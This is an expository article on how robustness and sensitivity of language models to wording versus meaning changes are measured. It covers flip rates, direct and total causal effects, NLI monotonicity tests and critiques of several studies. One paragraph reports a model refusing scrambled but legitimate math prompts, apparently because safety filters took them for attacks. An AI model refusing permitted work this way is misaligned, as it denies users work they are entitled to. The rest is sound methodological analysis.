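Most later tests compare a model's accuracy on original and altered problems. Of these, *MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) comes closest to measuring the direct effect of surface form. It rewrites 130 high-school-level competition problems into 520 versions with new stories and variable names but the same numbers and answers. In one, two dog walkers become two book collectors. GPT-5's accuracy went from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 96.1% to 96.4%. Some small models lost much more. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 63.8%.

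Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 grade-school problems in several ways and by increasing amounts. The table gives accuracy on the original problems, then a weighted accuracy on the altered versions, with the most weight on the most heavily altered texts.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
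|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 56.1% |

Paraphrasing lowered every model's score by less than four points. Conflicting instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or an order to disregard the task, lowered scores more. Whether these edits leave the correct answer unchanged is debatable, though, since a user who asks for a different calculation may want a different answer.

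Stronger models can also cope with much stranger edits. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Some reversed the words, some wound the text around a grid and some interleaved two problems, and the prompt always explained how to recover the original. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the worst-affected models with public weights lost more than half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts. They suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attacks. Such refusals lower accuracy but reveal nothing about the model's mathematical ability. Wrong answers may also come from failing to decode the text rather than failing to solve the problem.

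Small models remain sensitive to trivial changes. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 677 pairs of grade-school problems, changing either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a right answer became wrong, so their flip rates are not comparable with those of Stolfo and colleagues. The rates were 45.1% for Mistral-7B, 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. New number formats did more harm than new names in all three models.

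Further training can reduce this fragility in a model of fixed size by more than the small gain seen in Alpaca. *Beyond Compression* (2026) tests models on three paraphrases of each problem, with 16 attempts at each paraphrase. Before any post-training, Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, solved each of the three paraphrases at least once for 26% of problems. This rose to 58% after fine-tuning and 84% for the final version. Among the problems it could solve in at least one wording, the share it failed in another fell from 51% to 6%.

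### What a small drop in accuracy can hide

A drop in accuracy is the share of problems that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right, so accuracy can barely change even when many answers do. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for US undergraduates, using garbled strings or misleading words, such as "surfacearea" for a volume. Across 18 models, the median drop in accuracy was about 2 points for the strongest kind of renaming, but the median model failed 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Renaming probably didn't cause all of these failures, because a model that solves a hard problem once may fail it on a second attempt.

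Requiring consistency over many versions is even stricter. In a test of true-or-false verdicts on paraphrased theorems, *FormInv* (2026) finds that o4-mini was right 96.4% of the time but had a "semantic consistency rate" of only 80%. The test had 366 items built from 50 theorems, so about 13 wrong verdicts were enough for the model to fail the consistency requirement on 10 theorems.

Wasi, Khan and colleagues (2026) found accuracy losses of 1–5% for strong models on *InvariantBench*, a benchmark of 16 reasoning tasks. Full consistency across all versions of a problem was just over 48% for the best systems, below 5% for most, and more than 98% for people. Negi, Puccetti and Esuli (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about large models in *GSM-Identity*. On their altered mathematics problems, models with more than 70 billion parameters were more accurate than people and more resilient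 to the changes, while models with around 7 billion performed much as people did. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so neither shows how models compare with people in general.

### When the correct answer changes too

Some newer studies still test both robustness and sensitivity. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a check in which Gemini's answer should stay the same when the problem is paraphrased and change when its numbers are edited. The match rate for paraphrases was often above 95%. Others require the new answer to be correct. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) changes the numbers in a problem, recalculates the result and checks whether the model finds it. Models that do well on the original questions can still be unstable by this standard.

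Hao and colleagues rewrote each Putnam problem so that the setting and the answer changed but the plan of the solution did not. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.5% to 38.6% for o3. The five strongest models lost 10 to 12 percentage points more accuracy from these rewrites than from the average renaming. But a rewritten problem can also be harder. In the paper's main example, the original answer is a simple expression with a square root, and the new answer is the root of a cubic equation.

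The same difficulty affects GSM-Symbolic, a well-known test that changes only names and numbers. Researchers at Apple published it in 2024, after turning 100 grade-school problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, all with public weights and fewer than 30 billion parameters. They used a statistical model that allows some templates to be harder than others, and found a significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20.

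They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. When they had the models write short programs and let a computer do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. Editing the operands had therefore changed the difficulty of the sums as well as the correct answers, and part of the apparent reasoning failure came from arithmetic errors.

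## Can changes of answer be subtracted like quantities?

The subtraction identities hold for effects that are differences between numbers, such as two scores for a résumé. A flip rate counts how often two answers differ and ignores the direction of the change. Stolfo and colleagues used two flip rates for a rough comparison. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applied the same method to inference between sentences and also tabulated the total effect minus the direct effect. In one of its tests, a model's direct effect was larger than its total effect, which looks impossible if the direct effect is part of the total.

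### Sugar and brown sugar

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Rozanova and colleagues used pairs of sentences that share a context and differ only in one inserted term. In their example, the premise "I do not have any sugar" entails the hypothesis "I do not have any brown sugar" because brown sugar is a kind of sugar.

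Without the negation, the inference fails, since someone who has sugar may have only white sugar. The reverse inference then works, because anyone who has brown sugar has sugar. Logicians call this property of a context its monotonicity. An upward monotone context allows inferences from the narrower term to the broader one, and a downward monotone context allows inferences from the broader term to the narrower one. The correct answer therefore depends on the context's monotonicity and on which sentence contains the broader term:

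| Context | Narrower term in the premise | Broader term in the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Upward ("I have some…") | Entailment | No entailment |
| Downward ("I do not have any…") | No entailment | Entailment |

The causal graph resembles the one for arithmetic problems. The context affects the model's answer through its monotonicity and its wording, and the inserted word pair affects it through the relation between the two words and the words themselves. In the desired paths, monotonicity and the word relation affect the model's answer through the correct answer. A model could also take a shortcut by using monotonicity directly, for example by denying entailment whenever it detects a downward context. The study does not measure such shortcuts.

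To measure the other effects, Rozanova and colleagues started from 400 sampled examples and paired each with suitable partners from a dataset called NLI-XY. This gave four sets of paired inputs:

| Effect | Before (premise / hypothesis) | After (premise / hypothesis) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect of the word pair | There's a cat on the pc / machine | There's a cat on the tree / fruit tree | 22,640 |
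| Direct effect of the words' surface form | There are no students / first-year students yet | There are no people / women yet | 25,960 |
| Total effect of the context | You can't live without fruit / strawberries | All fruit / strawberries study English | 14,270 |
| Direct effect of the context's surface form | He has no interest in seafood / oysters | I don't want to argue about this in front of seafood / oysters | 20,910 |

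The correct answer changes in the two sets for total effects but not in the two for direct effects. Some of the sentences are very odd, such as those about fruit that studies English, and a model may get them wrong for reasons unrelated to monotonicity.

### The flip rates

The study covered eight models of the BERT type, which are text classifiers and much smaller than current chatbots. Many NLI models choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, but the researchers merged the last two labels, so every answer was either "entailment" or "no entailment". They also tested three of the models after fine-tuning on HELP, a small dataset that other researchers had built to teach this kind of logic; these versions count among the eight. The flip rates for changes of word pair were:

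| Model | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| bert-base-uncased-snli | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| The same after HELP | 0.332 | 0.361 |
| roberta-large-mnli | 0.343 | 0.613 |
| The same after HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 |
| bart-large-mnli | 0.342 | 0.618 |
| The same after HELP | 0.268 | 0.766 |
| infobert | 0.291 | 0.674 |

The small BERT model changed its answer about as often when it should not have as when it should have. Training on HELP made the two larger models both more robust and more sensitive, which was surprising because earlier work had suggested that HELP improved only the handling of contexts. The training also lowered the accuracy of roberta-large-mnli on MNLI, a standard benchmark, from 94.1% to 66.8%. Infobert, which in January 2023 led the rankings on a benchmark of deliberately difficult examples, had a smaller gap between its two flip rates than either of the larger HELP-trained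 models.

The models trained only on large general benchmarks mostly failed to change their answers when a change of context required it. Roberta-large-mnli was among the most robust models and among the least sensitive. Earlier studies found that it tends to treat every context as upward and to ignore negation. A model that does this answers from the word pair alone, so a new context rarely changes its answer, whether or not it should.

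This was the model whose direct effect exceeded its total effect. Rozanova and colleagues attribute the result to sampling error, which they expect because they drew the two sets of pairs independently, and they conclude only that the two effects are similar in size. Their explanation is plausible because both rates were low, so a small error could reverse their order. The error is also larger than the number of pairs suggests, because the 35,180 context pairs come from only a few hundred starting examples. But the two sets also contain different new sentences, and a direct effect can exceed a total effect even without sampling error.

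These models are far behind current ones. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six of 14 newer models judged the validity of syllogisms, a related kind of logical inference, with more than 95% accuracy. The problem with subtracting flip rates applies to newer models too.

### Signed changes can average to zero

An earlier version of the study, by Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, defined the total effect differently. It was the average answer after the intervention minus the average answer before it. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár showed what is wrong with this formula by applying it to a toy dataset with two contexts, two word pairs and a model that is always right. With the sugar sentences filled in, and with 1 for entailment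 and 0 for no entailment, his example looks like this:

| Context | Premise term → hypothesis term | Answer | Answer after the context swap | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have some… | brown sugar → sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| I do not have any… | brown sugar → sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I have some… | sugar → brown sugar | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| I do not have any… | sugar → brown sugar | 1 | 0 | −1 |

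Every swap correctly changes the answer, but the signed changes average to zero. The 2023 formula therefore gives an effect of zero, even though the model responds perfectly to the context. Huszár proposed averaging the absolute value of the change instead. For answers coded 0 and 1, that average is the flip rate.

The 2024 version defines its effects as flip rates. Its word-pair results match the 2023 results to the third decimal place for all eight models, so the researchers probably calculated flip rates in 2023 too but wrote down the wrong formula.

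Huszár also objected that the total effect is higher than the direct effect in at least one figure, which he thought should never happen with properly defined quantities. He probably meant the reverse. The total effect is higher for all eight models in the word-pair figure, and that is the desired result. The odd case is roberta-large-mnli in the context figure, where the direct effect is higher. Even with the order corrected, his objection is too strong, because the direct effect can exceed the total effect when two paths work against each other. His remedy of taking absolute values stops opposite changes from cancelling across examples, but the resulting effects no longer subtract exactly.

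### What two flip rates allow

To see what can be inferred from two flip rates, it helps to have three inputs that differ in a controlled way. The word pairs make this easy, because reversing two words reverses the relation between them:

| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | There's a cat on the pc | There's a cat on the machine | Entailment |
| Reworded | There's a cat on the fruit tree | There's a cat on the tree | Entailment |
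| Changed | There's a cat on the tree | There's a cat on the fruit tree | No entailment |

Let D be the flip rate between original and reworded inputs, which is the direct effect of wording. Let T be the flip rate between original and changed inputs, which is the total effect. We want to find E, the flip rate between reworded and changed inputs, which is the effect of meaning at the new wording.

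If the original and reworded inputs get the same answer, and the reworded and changed inputs do too, then all three answers are the same. The answers to the original and changed inputs can therefore differ only if the answer changes in at least one of the two steps between them. Averaged over many examples, this gives T ≤ D + E. The same reasoning works for any ordering of the three inputs, so D ≤ T + E and E ≤ T + D also hold. This is the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Together, the three inequalities give

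|T − D| ≤ E ≤ T + D

and E can't exceed 1. If the total effect is 0.80 and the direct effect is 0.20, the effect of meaning lies between 0.60 and 1.00. Subtraction gives only the lowest possible value.

The table shows how 100 examples can produce each extreme. The letters stand for the answers to the original, reworded and changed inputs, so ABA means that rewording changes the answer and the new meaning changes it back.

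| Case | AAA | ABB | AAB | ABA | D | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest E | 20 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Highest E | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Direct exceeds total | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In the last case, rewording flips 30 of the 100 answers, so the direct effect is 0.30. The change of meaning then flips those 30 back and flips 10 others. Only 10 answers now differ from the originals, so the total effect is 0.10. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives −0.20, which cannot be a flip rate. The true effect of meaning is 0.40, because the change of meaning flipped 40 answers.

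If there are only two possible answers, a researcher who keeps the results for each example can calculate E exactly instead of only bounding it. Let B be the share of examples on which both the reworded and the changed input get a different answer from the original. Then E = D + T − 2B. If the two kinds of flip were independent in the first two cases, B would be 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and E would be 0.68. With more than two possible answers, as in arithmetic, the reworded and changed inputs may get two different new answers, so E lies between D + T − 2B and D + T − B. Anyone who has run all three inputs can measure E directly by comparing the answers to the reworded and changed inputs, so the bounds are mainly useful for reading a study that reports only D and T.

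For roberta-large-mnli, the published rates for word pairs would put the effect of the relation between 0.27 and 0.96 before HELP and between 0.48 and 1.00 after it. The difference between total and direct rose from 0.269 to 0.478, but because the ranges overlap so much, we can't conclude from the rates alone that HELP increased the effect of the relation. The ranges also assume that both comparisons use the same new wording, and Rozanova and colleagues drew their two sets separately. This doesn't affect their evidence that HELP improved robustness and sensitivity, because that evidence uses each rate separately.

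The difference T − D is exactly the share of changed inputs whose answer differs from the original answer, minus the share of reworded inputs whose answer does. This isn't the effect one might expect. In the last row of the table, 30 answers differ from the original after rewording and 10 after the change of meaning, a net fall of 20. The difference doesn't show the 40 individual changes behind that net figure.

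### Paths that work against each other

Statisticians have long known that a direct effect can exceed the total effect. When the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, they call it suppression or inconsistent mediation, and *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) shows that the same calculation measures suppression and ordinary mediation. In a psychological questionnaire study, *Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale*, the direct effect of emotional organisation on physical disharmony was +0.21 and the indirect effect through another variable was −0.07, for a total of +0.14. Because these effects have signs, subtracting the direct effect from the total gives exactly the indirect effect (0.14 − 0.21 = −0.07).

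The same thing happens inside language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output with its output for a different prompt, then measured the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred next word. They held all the other layers fixed to measure the direct effect, and let the later layers respond to measure the total effect.

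The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. This is unexpected, because damage to one layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In the examples, a later attention layer contributed more than usual after the replacement, and some late layers that normally lower the score of the preferred word lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a replacement directly lowers the logit by 1.0, for example, the later layers add back about 0.7 and the total effect is −0.3. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect, with their signs, gives the later layers' response, −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7. With only the sizes, 0.3 and 1.0, the response could be 0.7 if both changes had the same sign or 1.3 if they had opposite signs.

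McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that could produce a total effect of zero. In self-repair, a backup component does nothing until the original fails, then supplies the missing signal. In erasure, a later component always subtracts whatever an earlier one adds, so removing the earlier signal also removes the subtraction.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, looked for evidence to distinguish a backup from a standing opposition. In four models from different families, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's response to whether a statement was true or false. They then weakened or reversed these neurons' signal in steps. A backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to each step. Within the signal's normal range, the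 responses were nearly linear. Of 81 later components, 52 reliably opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

Lines fitted to three signal levels also predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well. The opposition was therefore already present in the intact model. The proportion of opposing components may not be typical, because the researchers selected components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Still, cancellation between paths seems to be part of how these models normally work, so a small total effect is weak evidence that every path has a small effect.

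### Which output measures subtract exactly

Effects can be subtracted exactly when each is the difference between two values of the same score, each calculated from a single output. The score for the original input then cancels, as it did with the résumé scores, leaving h₂ − h₁, where h₁ is the score for the reworded input and h₂ is the score for the changed input.

The probability, logit and log-odds of a fixed answer are all such scores. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability and the total probability of all other answers. Distances between two outputs generally do not work this way, because they discard the direction of the change.

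Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.60 for the original input, 0.30 for the reworded one and 0.70 for the changed one. The table compares five measures on these invented numbers. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which comes first. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that compares both distributions with their average. The table gives both divergences in bits.

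| Measure | Direct | Total | Total − direct | True effect of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Change in log-odds | −1.25 | +0.44 | +1.69 | +1.69 |
| Change of answer (0 or 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| KL divergence | 0.277 | 0.033 | −0.244 | 0.489 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.067 | 0.008 | −0.059 | 0.119 |

Subtraction fails for all three distances, and the bounds also fail for the two divergences because neither obeys the triangle inequality. The direct and total KL divergences add up to 0.310, but the true effect of meaning is 0.489. The Jensen–Shannon values add up to 0.075, but the true effect is 0.119. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence does obey the triangle inequality, so a researcher who takes the root for each example before averaging can use the same bounds as for flip rates. Here those bounds put the effect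 between 0.17 and 0.35, and the true value is 0.345.

The relative changes in confidence that Stolfo and colleagues used cannot be subtracted exactly either, because each change is divided by a different probability. Using the logarithm of a single answer's probability would avoid this problem, since logarithms turn ratios of probabilities into differences.

Distances are still useful for detecting changes. Yang and colleagues point out that a flip rate misses a fall in the preferred answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.85, because the answer stays the same, but both divergences detect it. A researcher may therefore want to use a divergence to find an effect and a signed measure to split it into parts.

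Opposite changes in a signed measure can average to zero, as they did in Huszár's toy dataset. Choosing the direction separately for each example solves this. If the score is the probability of the answer that is correct after the meaning changes, a perfect model moves from 0 to 1 on all four of Huszár's inputs, and the average effect is 1. Ahmad and colleagues use a similar score, the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. When Yang and colleagues swap the gender in a text, they code a swap to female as +1 and to male as −1, so that a consistent bias does not cancel out.

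This also works when a company reveals its model's answers but not their probabilities. The researcher can count how often the model gives the new correct answer to each version of the text, and these shares subtract exactly. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses a measure of this kind to study cues that point to a wrong option. It runs each question with and without the cue and takes the difference between two proportions, which it calls a "flip rate". This difference can be negative, so it behaves differently from the share of changed answers.

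If the reworded and changed inputs have different new wordings, h₂ − h₁ is still the correct difference between their scores, but it includes the effect of the change in wording. Reversing a word pair changes the meaning while keeping the same words in both inputs, but most changes of meaning, such as from addition to multiplication in a word problem, can't be made this way.

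## Can the effect of meaning be separated from the effect of wording?

Changing a problem's meaning usually requires changing its words, so Han and colleagues (ICLR 2025) tried to estimate the effect of meaning by subtracting the effect of wording from the combined effect. Earlier studies had found that models do worse when a problem's names or phrasing change, and had concluded that models rely mainly on surface patterns. Han and colleagues argue that a model can be sensitive to wording and still respond to meaning, so a fair comparison has to measure both.

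### Deep and surface structure

The study uses two terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Deep structure is the core meaning of a question, and surface structure is the form that expresses it. In "What is 50 times 20?", the deep structure is the two numbers and the multiplication, and the surface structure is the format of the question. "How much is 20 multiplied by 50?" changes the surface structure but not the deep structure, so the answer is still 1,000. "How much is 10 multiplied by 50?" changes both.

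Han and colleagues define a "deep thinker" as a model whose answer changes whenever the deep structure changes and never otherwise. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, since "What is 100 times 10?" has a different deep structure but the same answer. As a rough ideal, it combines the sensitivity and robustness that Stolfo and colleagues looked for in models solving arithmetic problems.

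### An effect that requires an impossible text

Let Y(a, m) be the model's output for a text with meaning a and wording m. The original text has meaning 0 and wording w₀. After an edit that changes the meaning, the text has meaning 1 and wording w₁. Averaged over many questions, the equation is

Direct effect of meaning = (Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₀)) − (Y(0, w₁) − Y(0, w₀))

The first bracket is the total effect of the edit, and the second is the indirect effect of wording. The original output cancels, leaving Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₁), a total direct effect. Han and colleagues say they must hold the wording at its new value because the old wording cannot express the new meaning.

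The difficulty is obtaining Y(0, w₁), the output for a text with the new wording and the old meaning. Suppose the edit hides a number, changing "What is 50 times 20?" to "What is MASK times 20?" Nobody can write the text needed for Y(0, w₁), because it would have to use exactly the edited words and still ask for 50 times 20. In the résumé example, the corresponding text was an ordinary document with a woman's name above a man's work history.

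The direct effect of meaning also depends on what counts as "wording." If wording means every word on the page, then fixing it fixes the whole input, so Y(1, w₁) and Y(0, w₁) are the same output and the direct effect is zero for every model, however capable. The effect can differ from zero only if wording means less than the full text, such as the question format without the numbers. But an editor can keep that format and change the meaning, as in "What is 30 times 20?", so measuring the direct effect would require no subtraction. This narrower definition is harder to apply to commonsense questions, where no particular words carry the meaning by themselves.

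### The substitute

Han and colleagues replace the impossible text with a possible one. It keeps the original meaning, and its wording, which we can call w′, is as close as they can get to w₁. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on every question and keep the ones it answers correctly.
2. Edit each of these questions so that its meaning changes.
3. Write a second version that differs as little as possible from the first edit but keeps the original meaning.
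4. Run the model on both versions and record whether each answer differs from the original answer.
5. Subtract the flip rate for the second version from the flip rate for the first.

They use flip rates because many of the answers are words, which cannot be subtracted.

For tasks with obvious key words, the edit in step 2 masks one of them, and step 3 masks the nearest word that is not a key word. For the other tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrases the question so that a different answer becomes correct, then changes a few words to make the old answer correct again. These are two of the published examples, with the correct answers in brackets:

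| Task | Original | Meaning and wording change | Only wording changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | What is 50 times 20? (1000) | What is MASK times 20? (none) | What MASK 50 times 20? (1000) |
| Commonsense | Reading newspaper one of many ways to practice your what? (literacy) | Using newspapers to wrap gifts is one way to practice your what? (money) | Using newspapers to read articles is one way to practice your what? (literacy) |

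Suppose a model answers 1,000 to the original multiplication question, something else when the 50 is masked, and 1,000 again when "is" is masked. This question contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the estimate. If the answer also changes when "is" is masked, the question contributes 1 − 1 = 0. For Llama-3-8B, masking a key word changed 99.7% of the answers and masking a nearby word changed 26.4%, so the estimated effect of meaning is 0.997 − 0.264 = 0.733.

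The cost of the substitution is easiest to see with a numerical score in place of flips. The substitute measures

Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w′) = (Y(1, w₁) − Y(0, w₁)) + (Y(0, w₁) − Y(0, w′))

The first bracket is the effect that Han and colleagues want to measure. The second is an error, the effect of any remaining difference in wording between the two edited texts. Keeping the texts similar should make this error small, but nobody can check this because the error term also includes the impossible text. The procedure measures the total effect of moving from one edited text to the other, including the effect of wording.

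### Tests on twelve models

The twelve models came from the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Claude families, and the newest of them date from 2024. Han and colleagues tested them on five tasks. For each task they plotted the estimate against accuracy and fitted a straight line:

| Task | Questions | Edit | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit multiplication | 1,000 | Mask | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Word unscrambling | 1,000 | Mask | 0.60 | 0.85 |
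| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1,319 | Mask | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 1,221 | Rephrase | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Entailment between sentences | 70 | Rephrase | 1.64 | 0.86 |

Most estimates were positive, and R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was above 0.7 on every task, with more accurate models having larger estimated effects of meaning. Han and colleagues interpret a steep slope as a sign that a task demands more understanding for each gain in accuracy. The number of possible answers could also explain the order of the slopes, which are lowest on the three tasks with open-ended answers and highest on the entailment task, which has two options. A model that guesses on the entailment task is right about half the time without any sensitivity to meaning, so its accuracy can rise only from about 50% to 100% as the estimate rises from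 zero to one, which would make the slope steeper.

The correlation has more than one explanation. A weak model gets some questions right by luck, and almost any edit to those questions can change its answer. This raises the flip rate for wording and lowers the estimate, regardless of how meaning affects the model's answers.

Han and colleagues compared the two influences by subtracting the wording effect from the estimated meaning effect. By this measure, the GPT and Claude models relied more on meaning. The open models were more sensitive to wording, especially the smaller Llama models, and this sensitivity declined as model size increased.

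One of the Claude results, however, follows from the design. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rephrased the questions and also checked each new version by answering it. The procedure accepted a meaning-changing edit only if Claude's answer changed and a wording-only edit only if its answer stayed the same, with up to ten attempts. When Han and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these texts, its flip rate was bound to be close to 1 for meaning-changing edits and close to 0 for wording-only edits. Similar models may also have benefited, though the masking tasks don't have this problem.

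The study used a copy of Llama-3-70B with random weights as a baseline and reported its estimate as zero. The estimate is actually undefined, because this model produced gibberish and answered no question correctly, so there were no correct answers to keep in step 1 and nothing to edit. A model that guesses among the listed options would have been a more useful baseline, because it would get some questions right and its two flip rates should be about equal.

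### Training and shortcuts

The clearest failure in the study was Llama-3-8B on entailment, with an estimate of −0.071. Its accuracy was 45.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Han and colleagues suspected that the model had the relevant knowledge but was not using it, and tried four remedies:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | Estimated effect of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.457 | −0.071 |
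| Fine-tuned | 0.743 | 0.318 |
| Fine-tuned with instructions | 0.800 | 0.478 |
| Fine-tuned with instructions and two examples | 0.786 | 0.533 |
| Two examples in the prompt, no training | 0.771 | 0.455 |

The last row supports the researchers' suspicion, since two examples can hardly teach a model what entailment is. The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because the training data included the same kinds of edited text used to measure the effect. All the figures come from 28 held-out questions and their edited versions.

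The best support for the method comes from a second experiment, in which Han and colleagues created the reliance on a shortcut themselves. They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models to detect toxic comments, using training sets in which toxicity went together with any mention of a group identity in 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of cases. As that share rose, accuracy stayed high on new comments that fitted the pattern, but the estimated effect of meaning fell. On comments that broke the pattern, accuracy and the estimate moved together. A researcher who already suspected the shortcut could have found it by measuring accuracy on comments that broke the pattern. With the estimate, researchers can detect it without such comments, which is useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

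### What masking a number measures

Hiding the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" does more than change the meaning. It leaves a question with no answer. A model has no reason to reply 1,000 to it, whether it calculates products or has memorised them, so nearly every answer changes. An experiment on corrupted text shows how little this half of the comparison varies. Han and colleagues added, deleted or replaced a letter in a growing share of the words in each multiplication question, then repeated the procedure with Llama-3-8B. The third column below is the sum of the two effects they report:

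| Chance that a word is corrupted | Accuracy | Flips after masking a key word | Flips after masking a nearby word | Estimated effect of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.710 | 0.997 | 0.264 | 0.733 |
| 20% | 0.497 | 1.000 | 0.319 | 0.681 |
| 50% | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.448 | 0.550 |
| 70% | 0.093 | 0.994 | 0.556 | 0.438 |
| 90% | 0.031 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The flip rate for key words is always close to 1, so the estimate is almost exactly 1 minus the flip rate for nearby words. Here the "effect of meaning" is simply robustness to masking an incidental word. Han and colleagues suggest that corrupted text forces the model to depend more on surface information. The table is equally consistent with a model that has trouble reading the question and so gives less stable answers. (They also report that wrong labels in the dataset hardly affect the estimates, but the published figures for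 that test repeat the ones above digit for digit, apparently by mistake.)

The same arithmetic affects the comparison between meaning and wording. Let T be the flip rate after the meaning-changing edit and D the flip rate after the wording-only edit. The estimated effect of meaning is T − D and the effect of wording is D, so the difference between them is T − 2D. When T is about 1, a model counts as one that "relies more on meaning" if the wording-only edit changes fewer than half of its answers.

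The rephrased questions avoid the missing information, but those meant to preserve meaning do not always do so, because Claude checks only whether the correct answer has changed. In one published example, a question about what people aim to do at work becomes one about what they aim to do during overtime hours. In another, "Sarah has a pet. So Sarah has a dog" becomes "Sarah has a dog. Sarah has a car." The answer is "no entailment" both times, but the two texts differ in meaning. Masking can go wrong too. Han and colleagues name "half" as a key word in a problem about a robe, yet their list of key words for GSM8K omits it, so the procedure could mask "half" and count the result as an effect of wording.

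The flip rates are still useful for comparing sensitivity and robustness, as Stolfo and colleagues did, but the edits do not support calling the difference between the rates a direct effect of meaning. A researcher can also directly compare the answers to the two edited texts, which avoids the uncertainty of subtracting flip rates.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Han and colleagues argue that their estimate is more informative than accuracy because it combines two other causal quantities. In this setting, the cause is the change of meaning and the effect is a change of answer:

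- The probability of necessity (PN) applies to questions whose meaning and answer both changed. It is the probability that the answer would have stayed the same if only the wording had changed.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to questions whose wording alone changed and whose answer stayed the same. It is the probability that the answer would have changed if the meaning had changed too.

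With these definitions, the theorem is

T − D = (T / 2) × PN + ((1 − D) / 2) × PS

The halves arise because each question gets equal numbers of the two kinds of edit. (The published formula attaches PN and PS to the opposite terms, because its proof takes "the meaning stays" as the cause and "the answer stays" as the effect. The version here follows the definitions in the main text of the paper.)

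The theorem assumes monotonicity, which here means that if rewording alone would change the answer to a question, then changing its meaning would change the answer as well. Under this assumption, with no confounding,

PN = (T − D) / T

PS = (T − D) / (1 − D)

For Llama-3-8B on multiplication, PN is 0.733 / 0.997 = 0.735 and PS is 0.733 / 0.736 = 0.996. Substituting these into the theorem gives about 0.3665 + 0.3665 = 0.733. Each term is always half the estimate, because T × PN and (1 − D) × PS both equal T − D. The theorem offers a way to interpret the difference between the flip rates, but adds no information beyond those two rates.

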